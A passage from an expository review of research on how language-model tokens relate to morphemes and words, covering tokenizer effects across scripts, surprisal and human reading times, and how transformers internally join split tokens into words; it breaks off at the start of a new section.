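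Words that shared a token were also more likely to share a morpheme. But when a pair shared both, the token was spelled the same as the morpheme only 21 per cent of the time for GPT-2, 32 per cent for GPT-4 and 42 per cent for GPT-4o. Tests that only compare token and morpheme boundaries would miss much of this information. Even pairs with no morpheme in common were more similar if they shared a token, perhaps because of historical links like the one between "purse" and "bursary", or because the program that identified the morphemes missed some.

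The results depended heavily on the script. With GPT-2's tokenizer, tokens were more informative than strings of the same length only in the 26 languages that use the Latin alphabet. With GPT-4's tokenizer, this was also true of languages written in Cyrillic, for a total of 30. With GPT-4o's, it was true of nearly every language. The exceptions were Greek and Japanese and, on one of the two measures, Chinese and Korean.

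The older tokenizers did badly on other scripts because they often cut text into single bytes. An Arabic letter takes two bytes and a Chinese character three, so a token may be only part of a letter or character. In the sample, 63 per cent of Arabic words began with the same byte, and sharing it is almost no evidence of similar meaning. GPT-4o's vocabulary is twice the size of GPT-4's and covers these scripts better. It represents the three-letter Arabic word for "corn" with two tokens, while GPT-4 used four.

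This shows what a model could learn from its tokens, but not whether it does. Haslett and Cai found that GPT-4 scored worse on a general-knowledge exam in languages that had both little text online and uninformative tokens. Those languages also tend to be unlike English, which could explain the low scores just as well.

### What tokens distort and what they hide

*Tokenization Changes Meaning in Large Language Models* (Haslett, 2025) tested models' judgements directly, mostly with Chinese characters. Characters contain components called radicals, which often hint at the meaning. The characters for "tea" and "stem", for instance, both contain the "grass" radical. The standard computer encoding orders characters by radical, so characters with the same radical often begin with the same bytes, and therefore with the same token. Because the match is imperfect, Haslett could vary the radical and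 the token separately.

Haslett asked GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 whether pairs of Chinese characters had the same radical. All three did better than chance, but they were more likely to answer yes if the characters began with the same token. For GPT-4o and Llama, a shared first token influenced the answer more than a shared radical did. When asked how close the characters were in meaning, with no mention of radicals, the models also gave higher ratings to characters that began with the same token, by 0.26 points on a five-point scale for GPT-4o and 0.74 for Llama.

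In a similar experiment in 12 European languages, models had to pick the word that was unlike the other four. In one English example, all five words had the suffix "-ing", but "fermenting", "professing", "captioning" and "enveloping" ended with the token "ing", while "whimpering" ended with the token "pering". GPT-4 and GPT-4o picked the word with the different final token 34 per cent of the time and Llama 26 per cent, compared with 20 per cent by chance. When one word had a different suffix, the two GPT models picked it over 90 per cent of the time and Llama about 60 per cent. The models could evidently often recognise suffixes, and misleading tokens interfered only some of the time.

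Giving more words a token of their own would avoid misleading pieces, but it can also hide what words have in common. "Government", "governance" and "governor" are each a single token in all three models, so nothing in the input shows that they share "govern". The same problem occurs with Chinese characters. For pairs with the same radical, GPT-4 gave the correct "yes" an average probability of 0.99 when each character was three tokens, but only 0.22 when each was one. For GPT-4o, the averages were almost 1 and 0.43, though the first comes from only 17 pairs.

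This isn't quite a fair comparison, because characters that share a radical nearly always share their first byte. With three-token characters, the models could have answered correctly just by noticing a shared token. Still, the models did worse on single-token characters, which gave no such clue, even though those characters are more common. Models can recover some of the structure inside a token. They can learn from other text that a governor governs, and several studies have found that they can infer a token's letters better than chance. Haslett also tested words and characters in isolation, and context should weaken the effects. The experiments don't show whether tokens keep influencing a model after it has joined them into a word internally, or whether the influence dates from training.

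Tokens may also be closer to the pieces people use than they look. Haslett, Chan and Hsiao (2025), in *Large Language Model Tokens are Psychologically Salient*, again found that shared tokens inflated models' similarity judgements, in 17 languages. They then looked at how quickly people recognised the same words. French readers, for example, took 628 milliseconds to recognise *morphine* after *aspirine*, and 690 after *conclusion*. Much of that difference comes from meaning, but the two drug names also share a final token, "ine". Across the data, a shared ending sped up recognition more when it was a token than when it wasn't, after controlling for the ending's length.

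The analysis didn't separate tokens from suffixes, so readers may have been responding to suffixes that were also tokens. A second result is harder to explain by suffixes. English speakers sometimes respond to a word with one that sounds like it, especially if few words are close to it in meaning. Among words of a single morpheme, the letters the two words shared tended to form a token, and overlap in other letters showed no similar pattern.

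### Surprisal and reading times

Reading times offer another way to compare units. The surprisal of a unit is the negative logarithm of its probability given everything before it:

$$s(u_t) = -\log p(u_t \mid u_1 \ldots u_{t-1})$$

With logarithms to base 2, surprisal is measured in bits. A word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with a probability of one eighth has 3 bits. According to surprisal theory, which John Hale and Roger Levy developed in the 2000s, the more surprising a unit is, the more effort it takes to process. To test this, researchers use a language model's probabilities in place of a reader's expectations. They first predict reading times from word length and frequency, then add surprisal and see whether the predictions improve.

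The reading times are usually for words, while the model's probabilities are for tokens. Most researchers deal with this by adding up the surprisals of a word's tokens, a method that *Probing for Reading Times* (2026) still describes as standard practice. The probabilities of successive tokens multiply, so their logarithms add:

$$s(\text{decomposition}) = s(\text{dec}) + s(\text{om}) + s(\text{position})$$

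Nair and Resnik tested whether it matters that GPT-2's tokens aren't morphemes. They trained three simple models on the same American English text to predict the next item from the previous four. The items were words for one model, morphemes for another and GPT-2's tokens for the third. The researchers compared the models' surprisals with the reading times of 10 people reading newspaper articles and 181 people reading stories.

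Overall, the three models predicted reading times about equally well. But the tokenizer had split only 5 per cent of the words, compared with 25 per cent for the program that found morphemes, so the overall result mostly reflects words that the token model kept whole. The token model did significantly worse on the words it had split, and the morpheme model showed no such drop. An average over all words can therefore hide a problem with split words. The study covers only English, and its models were much simpler than GPT-2.

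Oh and Schuler (2025), in *The Impact of Token Granularity on the Predictive Power of Language Model Surprisal*, varied the size of tokens by building tokenizers with vocabularies from 256 to 128,000 tokens. The smallest vocabulary splits "journey" and the space before it into seven tokens, while the largest keeps the word whole. They trained models of three sizes with each tokenizer and compared the models with five sets of English reading times.

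Tokenization had a large effect even before training. An untrained model gives every token about the same probability, so the surprisal of a word $w$ depends only on how many tokens it has:

$$s(w) \approx n_w \log |V|$$

Here $n_w$ is the number of tokens in the word and $|V|$ is the vocabulary size. The improvement in the predictions, measured in log-likelihood, was 2,219 with a vocabulary of 256 tokens, 2,553 with 4,000 and 1,899 with 128,000. A small vocabulary splits almost every word, so the token count mostly reflects word length, which the predictions already included. With a large vocabulary, nearly every word is one token and the count barely varies. With a medium-sized vocabulary, common words stay whole and rare ones are split, so the count reflects both length and frequency. A model can therefore match reading times fairly well because of its tokenizer, without having learned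 anything about the language.

After training, a vocabulary of about 8,000 tokens, far smaller than GPT-2's, gave the best predictions on average. This advantage appeared mainly in the smallest models. The choice of vocabulary made much less difference in the largest models, which had 88 million parameters and are still tiny by current standards. I'd be wary of using the 8,000-token result as a general estimate of the size of human reading units.

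Larger tokens often worked better in a second experiment, which used sentences that mislead the reader, such as "The suspect sent the file deserved further investigation". Readers slow down around "deserved", where they discover that someone sent the file to the suspect. Models with larger vocabularies generally gave "deserved" a lower probability, perhaps because whole-word tokens make it easier to learn how words go together. No vocabulary size was best in both experiments.

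### Probabilities for any chosen unit

Kiegeland, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2026), in *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory*, argue that researchers shouldn't let the tokenizer choose their units at all. They separate the tokens a model uses from the unit inventory, which is the set of units the researcher wants to study. A unit parser is a rule that turns any string of tokens into a string of those units. The probability of a string of units $u$ is then the total probability of all the token strings $\sigma$ that the parser $\rho$ turns into it:

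$$p_U(u) = \sum_{\sigma\,:\,\rho(\sigma) = u} p(\sigma)$$

A model can usually write the same word as several token sequences, so the word's probability is the sum of the probabilities of those sequences. Mathematicians call the resulting distribution over words the pushforward of the model's distribution over token sequences. For example, GPT-2's tokenizer splits "don't" into "don" and "'t", but the model also gives some probability to other splits.

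Suppose a model has read "I" and the table lists every way it could continue with "do" or "don't" as the next word. The numbers are invented. The last column follows the Penn Treebank, a collection of grammatically annotated English, which splits "don't" into "do" and "n't".

| Tokens | Probability | Units if words stay whole | Penn Treebank units |
|---|---|---|---|
| don + 't | 0.090 | DON'T | DO, N'T |
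| do + n + 't | 0.008 | DON'T | DO, N'T |
| d + on + 't | 0.002 | DON'T | DO, N'T |
| do | 0.020 | DO | DO |

If words stay whole, the probability of DON'T is the sum of the first three rows, 0.100, and its surprisal is 3.32 bits. The standard method counts only the first row, which gives 3.47 bits.

With Penn Treebank units, all four rows begin with DO:

$$p(\text{DO}) = 0.090 + 0.008 + 0.002 + 0.020 = 0.120$$

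$$p(\text{N'T} \mid \text{DO}) = \frac{0.100}{0.120} \approx 0.83$$

The surprisals are 3.06 bits for DO and 0.26 for N'T. Adding the surprisals of the tokens "don" and "'t" could never produce these two numbers, because "don" contains all of DO and part of N'T. The total is still 3.32 bits, but almost all of it now falls on DO. Someone studying how people read "n't" would therefore predict very little effort, while someone who treats "don't" as one unit would make no separate prediction for "n't".

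Kiegeland and colleagues also distinguish units from regions of interest, the stretches of text for which a researcher wants a prediction. A researcher could use DO and N'T as units and add their surprisals to get a prediction for the region "don't". Unlike units, regions can overlap, and they can be as long as a sentence or shorter than a word. Some eye-movement researchers study the first three letters of a word, but GPT-2's first two tokens for "Predictive" are "P" and "redict", so its tokens can't give a probability for "Pre", which is a problem that using characters as units solves.

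Earlier attempts to calculate word probabilities relied on the space that many tokenizers attach to the beginning of a word. Kiegeland and colleagues object that this makes "Hale" at the start of a text a different unit from "Hale" later on. The approach also requires each symbol to mark a word boundary always or never, even though a comma separates words in "end, he said" but not in "1,000".

The pushforward is hard to calculate because the number of token strings to sum over grows exponentially with the length of the text and can be infinite. Snæbjarnarson, Kiegeland and colleagues (2026), in *Transducing Language Models*, show how to calculate it without changing the model. They write the parser as a finite-state transducer, a simple machine that reads one symbol at a time and writes out the converted text. Their main shortcut is to stop expanding a string once every possible continuation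 would count towards the sum. For example, to find the probability that a text begins with "ab" in any mixture of capitals and small letters, they can add the probabilities that it begins with "AB", "Ab", "aB" or "ab", without calculating the probability of every such text.

For harder cases their program drops unlikely strings, so it underestimates the probability by an unknown amount. A follow-up by many of the same researchers, *Stochastic Estimation of Transduced Language Models* (2026), replaces this step with random sampling, which makes the estimate correct on average. When they reran the reading-time analysis from Kiegeland and colleagues, the total surprisal of the texts changed by 106 nats (about 153 bits), but the conclusions stayed the same.

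That analysis used GPT-2 and the eye movements of 46 people reading 12 passages from Wikipedia. Surprisal improved predictions of how long people looked at words, whether the text was split at spaces or by Penn Treebank rules. It didn't improve predictions for single characters, which people rarely look at individually. For how long a reader's eyes first rested on a word, surprisal helped significantly when each space was counted as part of the word before it, but not when it was counted as part of the word after.

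These results can't show which inventory is best, because the scores aren't comparable. Changing the units changes the reading times being predicted and the lengths and frequencies used as controls. Nair and Resnik avoided this problem by predicting reading times for the same words throughout and changing only how the model divided them, and so did Oh and Schuler.

The framework therefore provides a way to get probabilities for a chosen set of units, but researchers must choose the units themselves. Kiegeland and colleagues' slogan is "bring your own units". Their method also needs a parser that divides each text into units in only one way. This works for English spelling, but they give a Chinese sentence that can mean either that an auction of ping-pong balls is over or that the ping-pong paddles have sold out, depending on how it is divided into words.

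The pushforward also doesn't provide a way to read a model's internal vectors, since it only adds up the probabilities of complete strings. *Probing for Reading Times* does calculate surprisal from middle layers, by applying the logit lens at each token of a word and adding the results. This works because the word is already in the text, so the method can't find the name of something the text never mentions, such as the black hole in the "event horizon" example.

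## Do models join tokens into whole words internally?

When a word is split into several tokens, a model usually builds a representation of the whole word at the position of its last token, starting in the first few layers. Researchers call this detokenization. There is good evidence that it happens for many words and that later layers use the result. It is less clear whether the model looks words up in something like a stored list, and nobody has a reliable way to list the words that a given model treats as one item.

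### How fragments become a word

Each layer of a transformer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward network. Through attention, each position takes in information from other positions. Attention consists of several heads, which work separately and can weight the positions differently. The feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position independently of the others.

A position can take in information only from itself and earlier positions, so the model usually can't identify a word or name before its last token. After "Space", for example, the text might continue with "Needle" or "station".

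*From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) describes two steps by which models join tokens into words. Its example is "unhappiness", which a tokenizer might split into "un", "h" and "appiness". Attention first brings information about "un" and "h" to the position of "appiness". Feed-forward networks in the following layers then turn the combined information into a vector for "unhappiness" and add it to the residual stream.

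Attention in Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers, fits this description. In layers 1 and 2 (counting from 0), the second token of a two-token word attended more to the token before it than a one-token word did. In layers 3 to 17, it attended less.

Some of this is visible in a model's weights before it processes any text. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, broke down the attention scores in GPT-2's first layer. Apart from some rescaling, one part of the score depends only on which two tokens are involved:

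$$e_i \, W^{QK} e_j^{\top}$$

Here $e_i$ and $e_j$ are the starting vectors of the current token and an earlier one, and $W^{QK}$ is a matrix the head has learned. For the current token "tarian", one head gives its highest score to "Liber", as in "Libertarian". For "iens" the top match is "sap", as in "sapiens", and for "Jackson" the best matches include "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael". Other parts of the score favour nearby tokens, whatever they are. GPT-2's first layer is therefore well suited to connecting fragments that belong together, but this layer's weights can't show what the model does with them afterwards.

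### Recovering the word from its last token

Kaplan and colleagues first tested whether a model represents words differently from nonwords. They took 10,000 English words of two to four tokens and made nonwords by shuffling the tokens, keeping endings such as "ing" at the end. They then classified each string as a word or nonword by comparing the vector at its last token with the four most similar vectors whose labels they knew. Accuracy was close to chance in the first layers of Llama-2-7B, rose steeply between layers 2 and 6, and peaked at 89 per cent in layer 13.

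The model might only be recognising tokens that often occur together. To check this, Kaplan and colleagues repeated the test with the second-to-last token of longer words, which also often follows the tokens before it. Accuracy reached only 61 per cent. The check isn't perfect, because the model has seen less of the word at that point and so has less information. The classifier also took "Unitarianism" for a nonword and "nonwith" for a word, which suggests that familiarity matters.

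A harder test is whether the vector identifies the particular word. The researchers took words that the tokenizer normally keeps whole and forced a split, for instance turning "cats" into "ca" and "ts". Because the vocabulary has a vector for "cats", they could check whether the vector at "ts" came to resemble it. They wanted to read the current word rather than the prediction of the next, so they used a variant of the logit lens that compares a middle-layer vector with the model's input vector for each token. They also split words by adding typos, such as "develpoment" for "development".

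Words that always take several tokens have no vector in the vocabulary to compare with, so Kaplan and colleagues used Patchscopes, which takes a vector from one run of the model and inserts it into the input of another. They prompted the model to repeat a word twice, but replaced that word with the vector from the original word's last token. They counted the original word as retrieved if the model wrote it out correctly. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B.

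| Type of word | Retrieved at the best layers | Retrieved in at least one layer |
|---|---|---|
| One-token word with a forced split | Over 80% (layer 15) | 93.2% |
| One-token word with a typo | About 40% (around layer 15) | 66% |
| Multi-token word | 64% (layers 5 to 7) | 77.4% |

Retrieval declined in later layers, perhaps because the vector starts to represent the next token instead. Three other models (Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Yi-6B) showed similar patterns.

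The multi-token words matter most because the tokenizer's vocabulary lacks them. But when the model repeats one, this shows only that the vector at the last token holds enough information to write out the word. A vector that held "un", "h" and "appiness" as separate pieces might pass the same test. The model never repeated 22.6 per cent of words, which is also hard to interpret. It may have no joined representation of them, or it may have one that doesn't work as an input.

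### Token erasure

*Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) found that reading a word's fragments from its last token's vector with a simple probe becomes much harder within the first few layers. If the vector held the fragments side by side, a simple probe should be able to read them.

Researchers trained linear probes on vectors from Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. Each probe was trained to predict a token from a vector at one layer. The token was at a fixed position relative to the vector: one of the three tokens before, the current token or the next one. The researchers then compared the last tokens of names, such as "Wars" in "Star Wars", with other tokens.

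At the last token of a name, the probes quickly got worse at identifying both that token and the ones before it. Other tokens showed no such sharp drop. The probes also got worse in this way at the last token of multi-token words in Wikipedia articles. The effect was weaker at the first and middle tokens of a name, and single-token names kept information about the token before them. These differences make it unlikely that the drop occurred because the probes had seen too few names in training.

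These results are compatible with the Patchscopes experiment, in which the model could still write out most multi-token words from the vectors in layers 5 to 7. If a probe can't detect "Star" in the vector at "Wars", that shows only that the vector no longer encodes the previous token in the usual way. If the vector now represents the film as a whole, the model may be able to reconstruct the tokens from it.

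Loss of token information is therefore a sign that the model has joined the tokens into a word. It doesn't prove that the model has a stored entry for the word, since the same loss could occur if the model computed a combined meaning from the tokens each time.

Feucht and colleagues turned the effect into an erasure score for any run of tokens. Let $d(t,u)$ be the drop, between layer 1 and layer 9, in the probability that a probe reading the vector at position $t$ gives to the correct token at position $u$. For a run of $n$ tokens from position $p$ to position $q$, the score is:

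$$\text{score} = \frac{A - B}{2n+1}$$

$$A = d(q,q) + \sum_{t=p}^{q} \sum_{\substack{u \in \{t-2,\, t-1\} \\ u \ge p}} d(t,u) \qquad B = \sum_{t=p}^{q} \sum_{\substack{u \in \{t-2,\, t-1\} \\ u < p}} d(t,u)$$

Both sums cover the two tokens before each position in the run. The score rises with $A$, the sum of the drops for tokens in the run (including the last token at its own position), and falls with $B$, the sum of the drops for tokens before the run. Dividing by $2n+1$, the number of drops, makes runs of different lengths comparable.

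Llama-2-7b's tokenizer splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which means north or east. For this four-token word, the score combines nine drops. Six involve tokens inside the word: "astern" from its own position; "he" and "ort" from the position of "astern"; "ort" and "n" from the position of "he"; and "n" from the position of "ort". The other three involve tokens before the word.

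Suppose the text reads "the northeastern", and that every drop for a token inside the word is 0.6 and every other drop is 0.1. These numbers are invented, and real drops would vary by position. Three possible runs would then score as follows:

| Run | Drops that raise the score | Drops that lower it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ort + he + astern | 4 × 0.6 | 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.1 | 1.1 / 7 = 0.16 |
| n + ort + he + astern | 6 × 0.6 | 3 × 0.1 | 3.3 / 9 = 0.37 |
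| the + n + ort + he + astern | 6 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.1 | 3 × 0.1 | 3.5 / 11 = 0.32 |

The whole word gets the highest score. Leaving out "n" lowers the score because information about "n" also disappears at later positions, and adding "the" lowers it because information about "the" mostly survives.

The procedure divides up a document by scoring every possible run of tokens and picking the highest. It then keeps picking the next highest run that doesn't overlap with those already chosen, until it has covered the text. Feucht and colleagues listed a model's implicit vocabulary by doing this for 500 documents and keeping the multi-token runs that occurred more than once.

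They got about 1,800 sequences from Llama-2-7b on Wikipedia articles. Of these, 30.6 per cent were multi-token words and 14.3 per cent were names. The list included only 1.6 per cent of the multi-token words in the articles and the same share of the names, partly because a word that occurs only once can never be included. But Kaplan and colleagues retrieved 77.4 per cent of multi-token words from the same model, so the erasure score probably misses most of the words that the model joins.

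With Llama-3-8b, only 5 per cent of the sequences were multi-token words or names. That model's vocabulary is four times as large, so fewer words need joining. Some of the other sequences were phrases like "gold medalists", which could be real units. Others were less plausible, such as ". After the Games she commented" together with the quotation mark after it, which was the highest-scoring sequence in an article about a Paralympic swimmer. There is no independent record of what a model treats as one item, so Feucht and colleagues could only compare their list with the items people would expect.

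### Which parts of the model join the tokens

Both 2024 papers mainly studied Llama models that are now old, and much of their evidence comes from reading vectors without changing them. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) used activation patching, which copies a component's output from one run of a model into another and measures what changes. They took words that are normally one token and split them into several. They counted a split as successful if, near the end of the model, the vector at its last token was similar to the vector for the intact word.

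Models don't join the pieces of a word after every split. Llama-2-7B handled "ad" + "vanced" almost exactly like "advanced" and predicted continuations such as "technology". After "advance" + "d", which is closer to the word's grammatical structure, it predicted "raft" and "iet", apparently treating the "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet".

Busigin and Pinter wanted to separate the effect of attention from that of the feed-forward networks, so they compared successful and failed splits that shared a token. "Po" + "or" gave a good representation of "poor", while "err" + "or" gave a bad one of "error". The last token is the same, so the difference must come from the first token, through attention. When they copied the output of attention at layer 1 from successful runs into failed ones, the vector moved 53 per cent of the way towards the successful word. In the example, the run that began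 with "err" would end up closer to "poor". The same copying had about an eighth as much effect on ordinary pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat".

Other pairs shared the first token, such as "fo" in "folder" and "food". Copying the output of attention now closed only 1 per cent of the gap, because attention delivered nearly the same information in both runs. Copying the output of layer 1's feed-forward network closed 53 per cent. Attention therefore carries a signal about the earlier token, and the feed-forward network combines it with the current one. The signal is only weakly aligned with the vector for the finished word, so attention alone doesn't produce that vector.

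This confirms the two steps that Kaplan and colleagues proposed, but places their start earlier. Kaplan and colleagues could best read multi-token words at layers 5 to 7, and words with forced splits at around layer 15. For two-token words, Busigin and Pinter found that by layer 2 the last token's vector contained most of the information the model needed to complete the word. These results are compatible, because a vector can contain enough information for later layers to complete a word before the vector resembles that word's input vector.

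The two papers disagree more about the second step. Kaplan and colleagues describe it as retrieval from an inner lexicon in the feed-forward networks, although they think of this lexicon as "soft", combining several vectors. Busigin and Pinter argue against retrieval of separate entries. When they gradually scaled up the feed-forward output at layer 1 from zero to its normal size, the representation of the word improved smoothly. This is weak evidence against a lookup, because gradually adding a looked-up vector for the word would also produce a gradual improvement. Varying the network's input would be a better test.

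Longer words take only a few more layers. Words split into six tokens reached the same point by layer 6, with the middle tokens passing on information from the first. All twelve models that Busigin and Pinter tested showed both steps. The number of layers varied mainly with how the models represent position. Models with rotary encoding, which gives attention direct access to the distance between tokens, needed 1 to 5 layers. Models that learn a separate vector for each absolute position, as GPT-2 does, needed 5 to 10.

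Early layers also predict whether a model will join a split word. In Llama-2-7B, a single direction in the layer-2 vector ranked a successfully joined word above a failed one 94 per cent of the time, although this test left out intermediate cases. Researchers could use such a probe to flag words that a model has failed to join. However, all these experiments used words that also exist as single tokens, because the method needs an intact word for comparison. They don't directly show how models handle rare words and technical terms that are always split.

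### Whether later layers use the joined word

A joined word could be present in a model without affecting the model's output. Kaplan and colleagues tested this by removing the feed-forward updates that the logit lens decoded as the whole word, which occurred in about 5 per cent of layers. For words ending in "-ing", "-ion" or "-est", retrieval fell from 85 to 18 per cent, while removing random updates made little difference. The result is somewhat circular, because they removed the updates that most resembled the word and then checked whether they could still find it.

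A second experiment avoids this problem. The model had to name the capitals of countries whose names the researchers had split in two. It got 88 per cent right normally, 74 per cent when the researchers removed random updates and 41 per cent when they removed the updates for the country's name. The model evidently needed those updates to answer the questions.

In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) split whole questions into single characters and looked for the original tokens in the models' vectors. They counted a token as recovered if it was among the top five candidates at any position. The table gives the results for a set of easy science questions.

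| Model | Accuracy with normal tokens | Change with single characters | Most tokens recovered at any layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 96.8% | −3.5 points | 96.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.6% | −2.3 points | 53.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 88.6% | −35.8 points | 69.9% |

The models rebuilt many tokens, but how many they recovered doesn't explain the differences in accuracy. Llama recovered more tokens than Qwen but was far less accurate. Timing seems to explain part of this, since Llama recovered only about a quarter of the tokens in its early layers and most of the rest too late to help. Qwen's strong performance suggests either that a model doesn't need to rebuild every token or that the readout misses some.

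Yang and colleagues also removed each original token's direction from the vectors of its characters. Accuracy fell substantially when they did this from an early layer onwards, but hardly at all when they started later. Stopping a token's characters from attending to one another had a similar effect, and in the early layers it also reduced recovery. This is good evidence that the models use the tokens they rebuild. But these are the tokenizer's own tokens, so the experiment doesn't show that models prefer words to tokens.

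Research on how models copy text gives better evidence on that point. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) studied four models, including OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b, and found two groups of attention heads. When a model is about to repeat "windowpane", split into the tokens "window", "p" and "ane", token induction heads attend to "window", the next token to copy. Concept induction heads attend to "ane", where the joined word should be.

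The researchers then disabled each group in turn. Without the concept heads, Llama-2-7b got worse at translating words and at giving synonyms and antonyms, but could still copy text. Without the token heads, it could no longer copy nonsense but could still translate. When they disabled 32 token heads and asked the model to copy a sentence, it paraphrased, changing "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines". Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop in a different form with the same meaning. Later parts of these models can evidently pass on a word's meaning without its exact tokens. The split between the two groups was weaker for single-token words, and less clear in Pythia.

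The paper's title refers to a theory of reading aloud, in which one route converts letters into sounds and the other recognizes the whole word directly. This theory differs from the dual-route theories of complex words, which are about morphemes.

Gong and colleagues cite this line of research, including both 2024 papers, as a reason to develop readouts whose labels can span several tokens.

### Adding words to a model's vocabulary

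If a model can use a joined vector as input, it may not need the separate tokens. Kaplan and colleagues used this idea to add words to the vocabulary of Llama-2-7B without changing its existing weights. For each new word, they found the earliest layer at which Patchscopes retrieved it and took the last token's vector $r$ from that layer. They left out words that Patchscopes never retrieved.

A vector from a middle layer doesn't have the right form for the model's input, so they multiplied it by a matrix $T_E$, which they fitted using the tokens already in the vocabulary. They then added a small correction:

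$$\hat{e} = T_E\, r \qquad e = \hat{e} + W_E\, \hat{e}$$

To produce the new word, the model also needs a row for it in the unembedding matrix, which a second pair of matrices creates in the same way. The model needs some training to learn the corrections, but this took at most 30 minutes on one GPU.

The table shows how often the model predicted the next token correctly. The last column is for a simpler method that represents each new word by the average of its tokens' vectors.

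| Text | Original vocabulary | Joined vectors added | Averaged vectors added |
|---|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | 52.2% | 51.9% | 47.3% |
| Biomedical abstracts | 51.7% | 51.1% | 47.9% |
| Arabic Wikipedia | 53.5% | 53.2% | 21.1% |

Accuracy fell very little with the joined vectors, and the texts needed 10.5 to 14.5 per cent fewer tokens. Kaplan and colleagues chose the new words from the test texts themselves, so the reduction would probably be smaller on other texts. The joined vectors also did much better than averaging, especially in Arabic, which is further evidence that a joined vector is more than a blend of its tokens.

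Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Defragmenting Language Models*, tested the method on newer models and in fourteen languages. A larger vocabulary would help speakers of some languages much more than English speakers. For example, the tokenizer of Qwen3, their main model, uses about ten times as many tokens for a text in Odia, a language of eastern India, as for the same text in English. After some further training of the token vectors, joined vectors worked better than the alternatives for most languages in non-Latin scripts, in several cases by about 20 percentage points. Averaging worked best for languages in the Latin alphabet. Joined vectors also did poorly in languages that Qwen3 doesn't officially support, probably because a model represents words badly in a language it has hardly learned.

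Mehta and colleagues also found that models often join tokens in stages. The name "Layla" is split into the tokens "L", "ay" and "la". Patchscopes could retrieve "Lay" at the second token in the first layer, and the full name at the last token in the fifth layer. When they added these intermediate pieces to the vocabulary along with whole words, they got two to three times as many new items from the same small set of texts, and shortened texts further in every language they tested. The pieces need not be morphemes, since "Lay" has nothing to do with the meaning of "Layla". Finding them also doesn't show whether the finished representation of a word keeps its parts.

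## Do models build complex words from parts or retrieve them whole?

Language models seem to both build complex words from parts and retrieve them whole. The vector for a word like "walked" is often close to what a general rule would predict from the vector for "walk", and the rule works for some words that have no vector in the vocabulary. But models also hold information about particular words that no general rule would supply, and seem to hold more of it for common words and phrases. The evidence fits a graded mixture of building and retrieval better than two separate mechanisms.

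### How to tell composition from storage

A model composes a word if a rule can predict the vector for the whole from its parts, and the same rule carries over to new words. The simplest rule adds a fixed vector for each grammatical change. Whatever the rule fails to predict is a remainder, $r$, that belongs to the particular word:

$$v(\text{walked}) = v(\text{walk}) + o_{\text{past}} + r(\text{walked})$$

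If the rule for combining a word's parts leaves a remainder close to zero for every past-tense verb, the model doesn't need a separate entry for "walked". If the remainder is large, the model may have stored something about the whole word, or the researcher may have picked the wrong rule. Word frequency helps to separate these explanations, because a model has more opportunity to learn about a common word as a whole.

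### Word forms as added vectors

Reif, Kaplan and Schwartz (2025), in *Vocab Diet*, counted about 24,600 English words among the tokens of GPT-4's tokenizer, but only 14,300 when they treated forms such as "walk", "Walk" and "walks" as one word. They asked whether a model could do without the extra tokens if it had one vector for each kind of change, such as capitalization.

To get the vector for a change $t$, such as past tense, they took every pair of tokens that shows the change, subtracted the base form's input vector from the other form's, and averaged the differences:

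$$o_t = \frac{1}{|R_t|} \sum_{(b,\,w) \in R_t} (e_w - e_b)$$

Here $R_t$ is the set of pairs, such as "walk" and "walked". They then fed a model the sum of a base vector and an offset, and used Patchscopes to see if the model wrote out the intended form. The table gives the success rates for Llama-3-8B. In the last column, a word counts as correct if Patchscopes could read it from at least one of the first ten layers.

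| Change | Words with their own token, at the input | Words without one, at the input | Words without one, in early layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital letter | 80% | 72% | 85% |
| Noun plural | 92% | 30% | 56% |
| "-ing" form | 83% | 17% | 34% |
| Past tense | 71% | 9% | 29% |
| Derivation (such as "walkable") | 31% | 0% | 3% |

The words in the first column are mostly the ones that supplied the offsets, so the other two columns better test whether the rule carries over. In those columns, the model read more than half of the plurals, which is impressive because it had never received these words as single vectors, but it failed on most past-tense forms.

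The offsets hardly worked for derived words. This could mean that derived words are less regular, as Butterworth argued they are for people. But Reif and colleagues calculated the "un-" offset from only three pairs and the "-er" offset from twelve, so the offsets may have been poor.

They also tested Arabic, German, Russian and Spanish. Among words without their own token, the model for Spanish read 60 per cent of inflected adjectives at the input, compared with 4 per cent for Llama-3-8B in English. The figure for Arabic nouns was 14 per cent. They used different models for these languages, so the differences may have little to do with the languages.

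In a more practical test, they removed about 10,000 word forms from Llama-3-8B's vocabulary and used sums in their place, for both input and output. They left out derived words and other forms that they couldn't read with Patchscopes, and trained only the offsets. The average score on nine benchmarks fell only from 62.9 to 62.1, although the score on one test of general knowledge fell by 8.3 points. A model can therefore work with composed words, but this doesn't show that it composes "walked" when the word has its own token.

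Vocabulary size may affect how much models rely on offsets. The offsets worked best in models with 8,000 to 10,000 English words in their vocabularies, such as Llama-2, and generally less well in models with about 40,000. Reif and colleagues think models with large vocabularies memorise more forms individually. This is plausible, because a model with a token for "walked" can learn that word's vector directly, but the models also differ in many other ways.

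Addition may also be the wrong rule at later stages. Xia and Kalita (2025), in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, tried to predict GPT-J's final vector by multiplying a middle-layer vector for the base word by a matrix. They calculated a matrix for each relation from eight examples. On other word pairs, this gave the same top token as the model 90 per cent of the time across 14 morphological relations, but only 40 per cent for other relations, such as facts about the world. Adding a fixed vector instead of multiplying failed for morphology.

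This doesn't contradict the offsets in *Vocab Diet*, because Reif and colleagues added them before the model had processed the word, whereas Xia and Kalita had to imitate many layers of processing. A matrix that works for new words is still a general rule, so a word's failure to fit an additive rule is weak evidence that the model stored it whole.

### Adding the tokens of a split word

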